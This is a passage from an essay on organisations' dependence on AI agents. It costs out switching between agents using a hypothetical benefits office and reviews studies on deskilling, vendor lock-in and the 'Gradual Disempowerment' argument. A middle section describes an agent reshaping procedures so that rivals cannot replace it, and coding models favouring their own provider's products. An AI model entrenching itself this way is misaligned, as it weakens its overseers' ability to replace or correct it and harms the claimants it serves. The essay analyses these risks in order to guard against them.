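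The office should check the agents' aims separately, because agents can share a disposition without making factual errors. If several developers trained their models to be especially wary of fraud, all their agents might ask people with irregular earnings for extra documents. The final decisions could be correct, but claimants might wait weeks longer or give up. A test that scored only decisions would miss this, so caseworkers should also compare which claimants each agent asks for more evidence and how long those claimants wait.

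Caseworkers may be the most independent alternative the office has, but they could share some of the agents' faults, since models learn from what people write. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters were biased on much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence, because the correlation is based on only five topics and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. Still, if the office is relying on its caseworkers to avoid a particular fault, it should test them on the same difficult claims as the agents.

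## Estimating the cost of switching

So far the benefits office's switching cost, C, has been a single figure of $1.2 million. To check it, an assessor would break it into parts, since the office can estimate each part separately and could reduce some much more easily than others. C should include only costs that the switch causes. If the office tests its agent every year anyway, that testing isn't a cost of switching.

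| Part | How the office could estimate it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding connections | Rebuild one of the agent's eight connections to other systems, for $25,000, and multiply | $200,000 |
| Rewriting and testing instructions | $50,000 for engineers, plus $30 for each of 5,000 past claims that caseworkers check | $200,000 |
| Moving memory and records | Export and reload a sample, then scale up | $100,000 |
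| Recertification | Ask the certifier and the lawyers for quotes | $150,000 |
| Retraining staff | 50 people for 40 hours each, at $50 an hour | $100,000 |
| Contract penalties | Read the contract | $0 |
| Work lost meanwhile | Assume that the new agent delivers half of its $450,000 a month for two months | $450,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1.2 million** |

The largest part of the switching cost, C, is what the office loses before the new agent becomes fully effective, and it never appears on an invoice. C has to include this loss because the formula for the tolerated shortfall treats the replacement as fully effective from its first day. Contract penalties are zero because this contract has no exit fee.

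Delay also makes switching less worthwhile. If the office needs six months to prepare, the incumbent keeps underperforming during that time, and the office has only 18 of its 24 months left to recover the cost. D then rises from $100,000 to about $117,000 a month. The first estimate of C may also be too low. If everything except the lost work cost twice as much as planned, C would be $1.95 million and D, without the delay, would be about $131,000 a month.

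### Parts that are easy to underestimate

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the developers of an application called Tursio rewrote its instructions to move it to newer language models. They built a set of representative tests first, but the effort was "still significant". The instructions grew from a few lines to a page because the newer models needed more detail. Verint's switch was easier because its old instructions mostly worked on the new models.

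How an office writes its instructions may affect how well they transfer. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports an experiment that cut prompts down to what one model needed and then gave them to five others. Prompts shortened for Google's Gemma 2 9B kept an average of 96.7% fidelity to the original requirements, and those shortened for Mistral Small 24B kept 88.8%. Prompts shortened for the other models did not work on every model. An office that trims its instructions to save on fees might therefore remove sentences that its next agent will need.

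Testing costs more than rewriting in the table, mainly because caseworkers have to decide what the right answers were, but the office can reuse those answers. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Kimberly Bloomston, the product and technology chief at the software firm 6sense, said that a bank of tests turns changing a model "from a leap of faith into a regression test", meaning a rerun of old tests to see what has changed. She said the hardest things to move are models the firm has trained further, search indexes built for one model, instructions tuned to a model's quirks, and the history of past evaluations. 6sense keeps these to a minimum.

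The office would pay a premium only once for each working history it moves to a new provider, so it should treat the premium as a small part of C and not as a permanent difference in price. The premium arises because providers often charge much less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes a test that sent the same history of 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to an incumbent with a full cache and to a new provider with an empty one. The new provider charged about 26 times as much as the incumbent, but 44% less than the incumbent would have charged without its cache. Once the new provider had processed the history, it had a cache of its own.

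The handover can cause unplanned losses. Suppose the old agent orders a payment and the connection fails before confirmation arrives. If the office has the new agent order it again, the claimant may be paid twice. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, simulated this kind of failure with artificial suppliers and no AI model. They tested three ways a supplier could act without returning an acceptable reply, with 50 variants of each. Always trying the next supplier duplicated the action every time. Their software instead stopped and recorded which supplier to check with. This avoids double payments but leaves some claimants waiting.

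Waghmare and Sufi also found that their software's check on a change of supplier would accept an empty list of test cases. An office that does this check by hand could make the same mistake by approving a new agent that had failed no tests only because nobody had run any.

Recertification depends on outsiders, so the office should ask them for a date as well as a price. In fields such as defence, recertification could delay a switch that is otherwise ready. The $100,000 for retraining is based on staff still knowing the benefit rules and having to learn only how the new agent presents its decisions.

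### Why the cost tends to grow

A customer can usually leave a provider most cheaply just after joining. Burnat and Davidson draw on the economist Paul Klemperer's 1995 work for their point that firms gain power over customers they have already won. Suppose two providers compete for the benefits office's first contract. Each knows that the winner could later overcharge the office by almost $2.4 million over two years without driving it away, so each can afford to offer up to that amount in discounts. If they compete hard enough, the office's upfront discount will equal everything it later overpays.

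Lock-in may therefore be harmless to a buyer who plans ahead and cares only about money. But the director who accepts the discount may leave her successor to pay for it. The provider could also recover the discount by spending less on quality, and claimants would bear much of the loss.

There is some evidence that AI firms charge little at first. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that they usually subsidise use of their products, so every department can afford to start using agents, and the organisation then has to maintain them all. There is less evidence that AI firms charge more later, at least in list prices up to 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which firms can use hundreds of models. It found that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private,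 generally stayed at the same price after release, and that new closed models launched at similar prices to older ones.

One explanation comes from Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro's 1988 model of competition with switching costs, in which a seller with many locked-in customers tends to charge them high prices and leave new customers to a rival. An AI provider cannot easily do this if it sells to everyone at one list price and still wants new customers. Competition can also protect customers who never leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that the Chinese firm DeepSeek's low prices have held down what other providers in China charge, even for customers who stayed with them.

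This protection may weaken when the market grows more slowly, and it doesn't cover contracts that a provider negotiates with one customer. Some terms have already changed. In June 2026 GitHub began charging for the tokens its customers used, and AWS was raising the price of reserving AI hardware, according to CIO Dive. These changes don't prove that the firms were exploiting locked-in customers, because their own costs may have risen. The benefits office should look at what it would pay on renewal, since it can't infer much about that price from a first-year discount.

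### Agents that make themselves hard to replace

Employees can raise the cost of replacing them too. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *Management Entrenchment* (1989) that managers may favour investments that are worth more under their management than under anyone else's. For instance, a manager who had spent his career in railways might put a company's spare cash into more railways. Shareholders would then lose more by dismissing him, so he could demand higher pay or more freedom.

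An AI agent that designs the procedures around it could have the same effect. Suppose the benefits office lets its agent reorganise the claim files, and the agent adopts a format that it handles well and other agents handle badly. The incumbent's value rises by $20,000 a month, to $520,000, and the best alternative's falls by $20,000, to $430,000. The office would notice the improvement in its service but not the fall in the alternative's value. D rises from $100,000 to $140,000, even if the cost of switching stays the same.

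An agent can make itself harder to replace without trying to. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested whether AI models that write code favour their own provider's products. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's ecosystem for the first file of a project in 149 of the 197 runs in which the choice was clear. In those runs, Google's products also made up about 90% of the choices measured in four later files. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 favoured its provider's ecosystem in only 54 of 198 runs, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus in 9 of 198, so the habit varies widely between models. Even if it comes from the examples a model learned from, the result could be much the same for the customer.

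Shleifer and Vishny's theory applies only partly to AI agents. In their theory, a manager gains from becoming irreplaceable, but when an agent becomes irreplaceable, the gains go mainly to its provider. An office can also read every procedure its agent writes and tell it to use formats that other agents can handle. Most shareholders don't have that much control over a manager. But an agent can write procedures much faster than people can review them. A practical rule would be to let the agent propose changes and have someone check whether another agent could work with each one before it is adopted.

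Memory makes an agent harder to replace even if its procedures stay the same. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several AI models, stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew how much he liked birds, and teaching another model would have taken too much effort. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4% of the 170 people it surveyed used at least two AI assistants, and takes this as a sign of low switching costs. Both can be true, because people can easily open a second assistant but may find it tedious to teach it everything the first one knows.

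In the benefits office, the agent might learn which employers send late payslips or which doctors' letters need a follow-up call. If it learned 20 such things a month, and each would cost $500 to rediscover, C would grow by $10,000 a month. After two years, C would be $240,000 higher and D would be $10,000 a month higher. The office could avoid most of this increase by having the agent record what it learns in the office's own files, in language a caseworker can follow.

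Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that such memory is also a source of power, because the party that remembers everything can choose which episodes to bring up. In their example, a user contests a decision and the provider cites archived conversations, but the user has no comparable record. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but an office could face the same risk. If it blamed its agent for wrongly rejected claims and only the provider had the logs, the office would have to rely on the provider's account to make its case. That risk is reason enough for the office to keep its own copy of the logs.

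### Two surveys by interested firms

In early 2026 Zapier, which sells software for connecting apps and AI models, surveyed 542 executives at American companies that paid for at least one AI service. Of these, 89% thought they could switch AI vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of that group said the attempt had either failed or taken much more effort than they expected. (The company's own write-up, Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, gives the sample as 500.)

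Those figures imply that at least 27% of all respondents had been through a bad migration and still expected to manage the next one within a month, perhaps because they had learned from the first. The 58% also counts a move that took three weeks instead of one the same as a move that the company abandoned.

IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports a survey of 1,000 senior executives, mostly at large organisations, conducted between February and April 2026. Of these executives, 71% said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, and 57% said that replacing a core model would require them to untangle or rebuild their systems. Another question found that 56% expected moving core AI systems to another vendor to take at least six months. The average estimate for moving their data alone was 145 days.

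Four weeks and six months are far apart, but the two surveys covered different things. A "vendor" in Zapier's survey might supply a chatbot for the marketing team, whereas IBM asked about core systems at big companies. The benefits office, whose agent decides every claim, is closer to IBM's case. Both firms also gain if customers worry about lock-in. Zapier recommends its own software for swapping models, and IBM's report promotes mainframes, which IBM makes. Neither survey measured how long a switch took, so the office shouldn't take its C from them, though they do give it good reason to distrust any estimate from someone who hasn't tried switching.

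### What buyers do

Records of what firms buy are better evidence than executives' opinions, but they are mixed. Demirer and colleagues found very fast turnover on OpenRouter. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of usage that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. Yet in any given month, more than half of the firms studied used only one model, and most of the rest put over 90% of their usage on one. The share of firms using several models had risen from about 25% to 50% in two years, but the researchers think most of these firms were experimenting.

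High turnover doesn't show that customers find it easy to leave a provider. A new Sonnet model from Anthropic mostly took usage from older Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models. Much of the movement between companies may also have come from new projects, which had no existing setup to move. OpenRouter is designed to make changing models easy, so its customers probably face lower switching costs than a benefits office would. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, which both sell AI services, but their data measured usage rather than opinions.

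Price differences are hard to interpret. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 87% cheaper than closed ones that did equally well on benchmarks, but still had less than 30% of usage by the end of 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) takes a similar gap as evidence that buyers pay for reliability, for integration and to avoid migrating. But migrating is easy on OpenRouter, so buyers there may have thought the closed models were better than their benchmark scores suggested, or trusted them more with private data. The same paper notes that a startup called Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, so a large enough saving can persuade even a firm that depends heavily on one model.

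Larger companies appear to add providers more often than they change them. Surveys cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) found that only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of companies using at least three model families rose from 68% to 81%. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees so it could use several outside models and avoid being "beholden to any one model provider". But a company can have three providers and still depend entirely on one for a particular job. IBM's survey found that organisations had several AI vendors mainly because their departments had chosen separately, and deliberate protection against lock-in ranked last among the reasons. If the benefits office used one firm's agent for claims and another's for press releases, it would have two providers but no tested replacement for either.

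Waghmare and Sufi cite the European Central Bank's finding that, at the end of 2023, 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to other companies were difficult or impossible to substitute. Few of those functions would have involved AI agents, but deciding claims is a critical function of the same kind.

### What standards and laws make portable

Common standards could reduce C by letting the office keep things it would otherwise have to rebuild, but each standard covers only part of what an agent depends on.

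| | What the office could take with it | What it would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connections to databases and other tools | Sign-in arrangements, and the old agent's skill with the tools |
| Agent2Agent | A way of passing tasks between agents | Any assurance that the next agent does the tasks well |
| Open weights | The model | The old host's speed, limits and way of handling errors |
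| Exportable memory | Notes, logs and records | The old model's way of interpreting them |
| EU Data Act | The office's data | The provider's trade secrets |

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools. An office that wanted to try three agents with eight systems might need 24 separate connections without the protocol. With it, the office needs one connector for each system and one client for each agent, or 11 pieces of software in total. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* finds that the protocol lowers switching costs, but that the programs running the agents still handle sign-in and the choice of model in their own ways. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies describe their abilities and exchange tasks. If the office's claims agent worked with a separate fraud-checking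 agent, Agent2Agent would let the office replace either one without redesigning how the two communicate.

Some organisations build their own equivalent. Sri Lanka Telecom told the IBM Institute for Business Value that changes by big cloud firms had forced it to keep reworking its systems, so it put a gateway between its applications and the models. It can now change models with little effect on the applications. But an organisation that builds a gateway also has to maintain it and make sure someone can replace it.

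Open weights let an office change the company that hosts a model without changing the model, but the service can still change. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for open models, speed, reliability, maximum text length and error handling depended on the host. Changing hosts also doesn't fix faults in the model itself, such as misreading a rule.

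Exported memory is useful only if the next agent can read it. Plain notes usually transfer without trouble, but some systems store information about each user as a string of numbers that only one model can interpret. *Don't Start Over* (2026) proposes training a small converter to translate these strings for a new model, so that the office would not have to learn about every user again. The office would still need to test whether the new model interpreted the converted strings the same way.

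The European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch since 12 September 2025. As adopted, it lets a provider require up to two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch. However, the Act does not treat early termination penalties as switching charges, so a fee like the $600,000 one in the earlier example could still apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter duties for some custom-made services and for smaller providers, so an office should check which rules apply to its contract.

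Neither the standards nor the Act can transfer tested behaviour to a new agent. The benefits office knows how its current agent treats self-employed claimants from years of its decisions, but would have to learn this again with a new one. This limits how much portability alone can save, as the office's figures show.

| Part | At first | With portable connections and records | With a test bank and trial period as well |
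|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Instructions and testing | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Memory and records | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Recertification | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Retraining | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Lost work | $450,000 | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| **Switching cost (C)** | **$1.2 million** | **$1 million** | **$600,000** |
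| **Tolerated shortfall (D)** | **$100,000** | **$92,000** | **$75,000** |

Portable connections and records save $200,000 but lower D by only about $8,000 a month. To halve C, the office also has to keep a bank of claims that caseworkers have already decided and let the new agent practise on real claims before it takes over. D then falls to $75,000 a month, or 15% of the incumbent's value instead of 20%.

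The office saves the $600,000 only if it switches, so if it estimated a one-in-four chance of switching, the expected saving would be $150,000. But it would gain some protection even if it didn't switch, because D would be $25,000 a month lower. A test bank that cost $50,000 a year to keep up to date would probably be worth having.

Reducing C can lower D only so far. Even if switching were free, D would be $50,000 a month, because the best alternative is worth that much less than the incumbent. If the alternative shared 60% of the incumbent's fault, D would be $125,000 even with free switching, more than the office's original figure without shared fault. An office that already has good connectors may therefore strengthen its authority more by finding a better or more independent alternative than by reducing C further.

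### Whether agents will do the migration

Some people expect lock-in to fade because AI agents will do the work of switching, much of which is writing code and text, which agents do well. Researchers have already begun to automate rewriting instructions. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) describes a method that starts from instructions written for one model, tests them on another, and corrects what goes wrong while protecting the parts that still work. A simpler method that only reacts to errors can quickly overwrite instructions that the rest depend on.

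For the benefits office, agents could plausibly take over the connections, the transfer of records and the engineers' share of the instructions, which together cost $350,000. If agents did this work for a tenth of the price, C would fall to $885,000 and D to about $87,000 a month. This would save more than portable connections and records would, but most of C would remain because caseworkers would still have to check the claims, the certifier to approve the agent, and the staff to learn to work with it.

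*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a general reason to expect this. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time. The paper also warns against using AI to check AI. Its argument is theoretical, and verification could get cheaper than it predicts. For example, an agent could pick out the few hundred claims that a new system handles differently, so caseworkers needn't read all 5,000. But the caseworkers would then miss any errors that the old and new systems share.

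Automated migration could carry over the problem the office wanted to leave behind. The quickest way for an agent to set up its own replacement, or a rival's, is to adjust the new system until it reproduces the incumbent's past decisions. If the incumbent rejected valid claims from self-employed people, the new system would reject them too. Suppose migrating this way cut C to $600,000 but raised s from 0 to 0.5. D would be $75,000 divided by 0.5, or $150,000 a month, so the office would be more dependent than before the cost of switching fell.

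Cheaper engineering also means the office has more to migrate. Carlsson describes companies building thousands or even tens of thousands of agents. If the benefits office's agent could add a new connection in an hour, the office might soon have 80 instead of eight, some of them undocumented. Moving each one would cost less, but someone would still have to find them all and decide whether each worked properly afterwards.

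The argument that agents will reduce lock-in is most convincing for work that people can check quickly, such as replacing a chatbot that drafts routine letters. An office whose agent decides benefit claims could let agents do the rewriting needed for a switch, but caseworkers should first work out the correct decisions from the benefit rules, without looking at what the current agent decided.

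## Whether people could do without AI agents

The benefits office has so far compared its agent mainly with other agents. If it switched to a rival, AI would still decide the claims. Giving the work back to caseworkers is a separate option, and an office may have one option without the other. In most disputes a rival agent is enough. If the provider doubles its fees, for example, the office needs a cheaper agent and has no reason to hire people.

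The office needs people to replace its agent if every other agent on the market has the same fault, or if the dispute is about whether AI should do the work at all. If a court ruled that a person must decide every disability claim, switching to a better agent would not help the office comply. Without enough caseworkers, it would have to break the law or leave claimants waiting. A government elected on a promise to take AI out of benefit decisions would have the same problem. It would have the formal authority to end AI's role but, without enough caseworkers, no practical way to do so.

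### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023 and lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the concerns. Researchers have used the ban to study what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool. They compared the public activity of Italian programmers with that of programmers in nearby countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

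*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. While ChatGPT was banned in Italy, Italian users' output (new projects, changes to code and proposed changes) fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Users with older accounts showed no significant change.

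By contrast, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found that the ban had no significant overall effect on output. They compared the four working days before the ban with the first four after it, among more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Less experienced Italians became slightly more likely to produce something. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong.

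An earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. That figure covered only software releases, which are rare, by users who listed an organisation on their profile. Broader measures of the same users' output showed no significant change.

The two research teams also disagree about what programmers could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, whereas Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had yet launched in the countries they studied. Both teams say that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working. Some Italians also got round the ban, judging by a jump within days in searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location. The studies therefore measure only the effect of partly losing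 one tool. Bonabi and colleagues estimated the fall at about 8%, 3%, 1% and 7% in successive weeks, and only the first estimate was clearly different from zero.

*AI and jobs*, a review of research on generative AI by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials but generally lower gains in natural experiments like the Italian one.

The ban is now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, so nearly all the programmers who lost access had recently worked without it. They had also used it as an assistant and remained responsible for the code. A benefits office that uses an agent to decide claims would need another way to decide them if it lost the agent.

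### Four days without a chatbot

By 2026, some workers had used chatbots for most of their careers. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked heavy users in South Korea to avoid chatbots for four consecutive working days. They analysed interviews and 200 diary entries from ten people, six of whom were students.

The participants could still work without the chatbot, but they were slower and often accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and another worked overtime or rearranged her schedule. They were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot. Some also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

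Remarks by two participants suggest that the study understates how dependent such people are. One was putting tasks off until the four days were over. Another said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. The study therefore did not cover the work she was least able to do alone.

Oh and colleagues studied ten volunteers chosen for their heavy use, so the results cannot show how common such dependence is. The study also relied on what people reported and did not check the quality of their work. Oh and colleagues warn against treating every difficulty as a loss of skill, since people had organised their work around instant help. Similarly, if an office removed its agent, its caseworkers might still know the rules but struggle to meet deadlines based on the agent's speed.

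### Endoscopists and unaided skill

Better evidence about skill comes from medicine. Endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on their screens. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The study included only examinations done without AI.

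In the three months before the AI system arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without the AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

If they are right, the result is worrying because some practice may not be enough to preserve a skill. The endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations without AI during the second period, yet their unaided detection fell.

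But something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more of the patients on their waiting lists. The centres did almost twice as many of the examinations in the study as before, so the patients and the doctors' workload may both have differed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it is a reason to suspect that something besides lost skill lowered detection. On the other hand, the later group included more men, who tend to have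 more adenomas, and this should have raised detection.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

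| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection changed significantly from the first phase to the last. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced group, because three of its seven members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

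The two results may be compatible. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a three-year study at one centre that also found no decline in unaided detection, though the team included developers of the AI system. A benefits office can't infer from this evidence whether its caseworkers have kept their skills, so it would have to test them without the agent.

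### What short withdrawals miss

All these studies measured people who already knew how to do most of their work, or who could put off the rest. None looked at an office where an agent had decided every claim for ten years. If such an office started with 50 caseworkers and 10% of those remaining left each year, about 30 would still be there after five years and 17 after ten. Those 17 would not have decided a claim for a decade, and anyone hired since would never have decided one there.

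Long dependence on agents also causes changes that tests of individual skill would not detect. The office may have removed the screens where caseworkers once entered decisions, or promised claimants an answer within an hour. Colleges may have stopped teaching the benefit rules because nobody was hiring caseworkers. By contrast, programmers who lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023 could still turn to manuals and colleagues who had learned without it.

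A short withdrawal can also make people look more dependent than they are. The first days are probably the hardest, because people have to find old instructions, reset deadlines and remember whom to ask. An office that handled only 2,000 claims in its first week without the agent might handle twice that in its sixth. An office that coped well for four days by postponing difficult claims might do much worse by the sixth week. The results of a short test therefore need correcting for two opposite effects, and nobody has measured how large either is after years of dependence.

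### The office without agents

The formula for the tolerated shortfall works for people as well as for agents. Suppose the office would need 50 more caseworkers to decide all 10,000 claims, at 200 each a month. If correct decisions are worth $520,000 a month before costs, and each caseworker costs $8,400, their work would be worth $100,000 a month after wages. (The incumbent is worth $500,000 because its fees are only $20,000.) Recruiting and training the caseworkers would cost $48,000 each, or $2.4 million in total. Then

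D = ($500,000 − $100,000) + $2.4 million/24 = **$500,000 a month**.

That is 100% of the incumbent agent's value. Even if the agent produced nothing useful, the office would only break even by replacing it with people, because two years of their work would be worth exactly what it cost to rebuild the staff. Replacing the agent would make financial sense only if it did more harm than good, for instance by making decisions so bad that the office had to pay compensation.

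The caseworkers in this example are as accurate as the agent, and the difference in value comes entirely from wages. Cheaper recruitment would therefore help only a little, because D would still be $400,000 a month even if the office could rebuild its staff at no cost.

People would be a better replacement than the rival agent if the rival shared more than 80% of the incumbent's fault, and a worse one if it shared less. At 80%, switching to either would have a D of $500,000. Even above 80%, the office would gain by hiring people only if the incumbent's value fell below zero, so with these figures it has no credible exit from a fault that nearly every agent shares.

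The office would have a much better exit if it took back only the claims that the agents get wrong. Suppose the shared fault affects 1,000 claims a month from self-employed people. Five caseworkers could decide those claims for $42,000 a month, and recruiting and training them would cost $240,000, or $10,000 a month over two years. If the agent's fees stayed the same, the office would gain by taking those claims back once the fault cost more than $52,000 a month. That threshold is about a tenth of the incumbent's value and doesn't depend on how many other agents make the same mistake.

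A partial exit works only if the office can tell which claims to take back from the agent. It could easily pick out the self-employed, but not claimants whom the agent rejects for no known reason. A partial exit also wouldn't satisfy a court that forbids AI to decide any claims. The office would then have to pay people to decide every claim, or ask the government to change the law.

### Keeping people able to do the work

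Keeping 50 caseworkers in reserve would cost $420,000 a month, 84% of what the agent is worth. Few offices would pay that much for a precaution. Five would cost $42,000 a month, and they could keep their skills by deciding the random sample of claims that the office uses to check its agent. As soon as they found the fault, the office could move them to the self-employed claims without recruiting anyone.

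The five caseworkers should decide whole claims, including difficult ones. A caseworker who only approves the agent's decisions may learn to read them quickly but be unable to make her own. The Polish study suggests that even regular unaided work might not be enough to maintain this skill, so the office should record how accurate the caseworkers are and how long each claim takes them. If their accuracy fell or claims took longer, the office could give them more time working without the agent.

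Using AI does not necessarily make people worse at a job. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, users with mid-range experience took up 15.2% fewer new programming languages, which Bonabi and colleagues take as a sign that ChatGPT had been helping them learn. The office could reasonably let new caseworkers practise with an agent that explains the rules, as long as the office then tests them without one.

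Written procedures are cheaper than staff, but they go out of date and leave things out. The instruction "Check the claimant's income" doesn't help someone who doesn't know which business costs to deduct. The office could find such gaps by asking a new caseworker to decide 20 old claims using only the written procedures. It would also need forms and screens that people can use, because the procedures are little use if only the agent can enter a payment.

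In an emergency, people would not have to do everything the agent does. If 8,000 of the monthly claims were renewals, the office could keep paying those claimants what they had received the month before, and ten caseworkers could decide the 2,000 new claims. Some claimants would get too much or too little until someone reviewed their claims, but they would have money for food and rent, and the office could stop using the agent without first finding 50 caseworkers. The government would have to authorise these payments in advance, because the office might otherwise have no right to pay claims that nobody had reviewed.

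### When no firm can give up AI alone

A public benefits office has no competitors that could take its claimants. Most firms do, so even a firm that is free to switch to another agent may be unable to stop using agents altogether without losing customers to its competitors.

Suppose ten firms prepare payslips for other businesses. Each payslip costs them $8 with agents and would cost $12 with people, and they sell it for $10. If only one firm gave up agents, it would lose $2 on every payslip at the current price, and it would lose its customers if it charged more. If all ten gave up agents together, they could each charge $14 and make the same profit per payslip as before. Customers would pay $4 more per payslip and might buy somewhat fewer.

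The cost to one firm of giving up AI agents alone is thus a poor guide to the cost of all firms giving them up together. A firm that did so alone could go bankrupt, but much of its loss would be its rivals' gain, so adding up each firm's losses would not give the cost to society. A single firm's estimate is also too low in one respect, because it might assume that the firm could hire experienced payroll clerks. If there were enough clerks for only three of the ten firms, the other seven would have to train their own.

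The firms can leave together only if they keep an agreement or obey a law, and foreign firms could still sell payslips for $10. In 2023, some Italian programmers similarly complained that the ban on ChatGPT threatened the country's competitiveness, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky. Individual workers feel the pressure too. Oh and colleagues report that one of the South Korean participants had once thought that using a chatbot was cheating, but had come to believe that "you're the only one losing out if you don't".

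### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of pressure could permanently deprive humanity of its influence, without any AI system seizing power or suddenly becoming much more capable. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. An institution that neglected its people too badly would eventually stop functioning.

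If AI can do most of this work better or more cheaply, competition will push firms and states to use it. They will then need people less and have less reason to look after them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits, for instance, would depend less on its citizens' work than one funded by taxes on wages. Laws and elections might remain, but the people who relied on them would have less bargaining power.

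Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people could not count on one institution to correct another. Voters might want to restrain companies that had replaced their workers, but the companies could use their wealth to influence politicians, and AI systems might produce much of what voters read. Each change could look reasonable to whoever made it, and people might not be able to reverse the result.

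The benefits office asks whether it could replace its AI agents, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will be able to replace people. On Emerson's account of power, people lose power as they come to depend on AI and lose more as institutions stop depending on people, and each of these changes makes the other worse.

The argument depends on whether formal rights would survive if people were no longer economically necessary. Pensions are weak evidence that they might. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies spend a great deal on their pensions, largely because retired people vote. But these states still need most other adults to work, and many of those adults expect to draw a pension themselves. Competitive pressure may also be weaker than the argument requires, since governments have long restricted profitable practices such as child labour, though they did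 so when they still needed workers and soldiers.

### The comparison with electricity

A modern city can't do without electricity for long, but few people would say that its residents have lost authority over their lives to the grid. They can change suppliers, vote for governments that regulate the power companies, and decide what to use the electricity for. Perhaps people could depend as heavily on AI and still be in charge.

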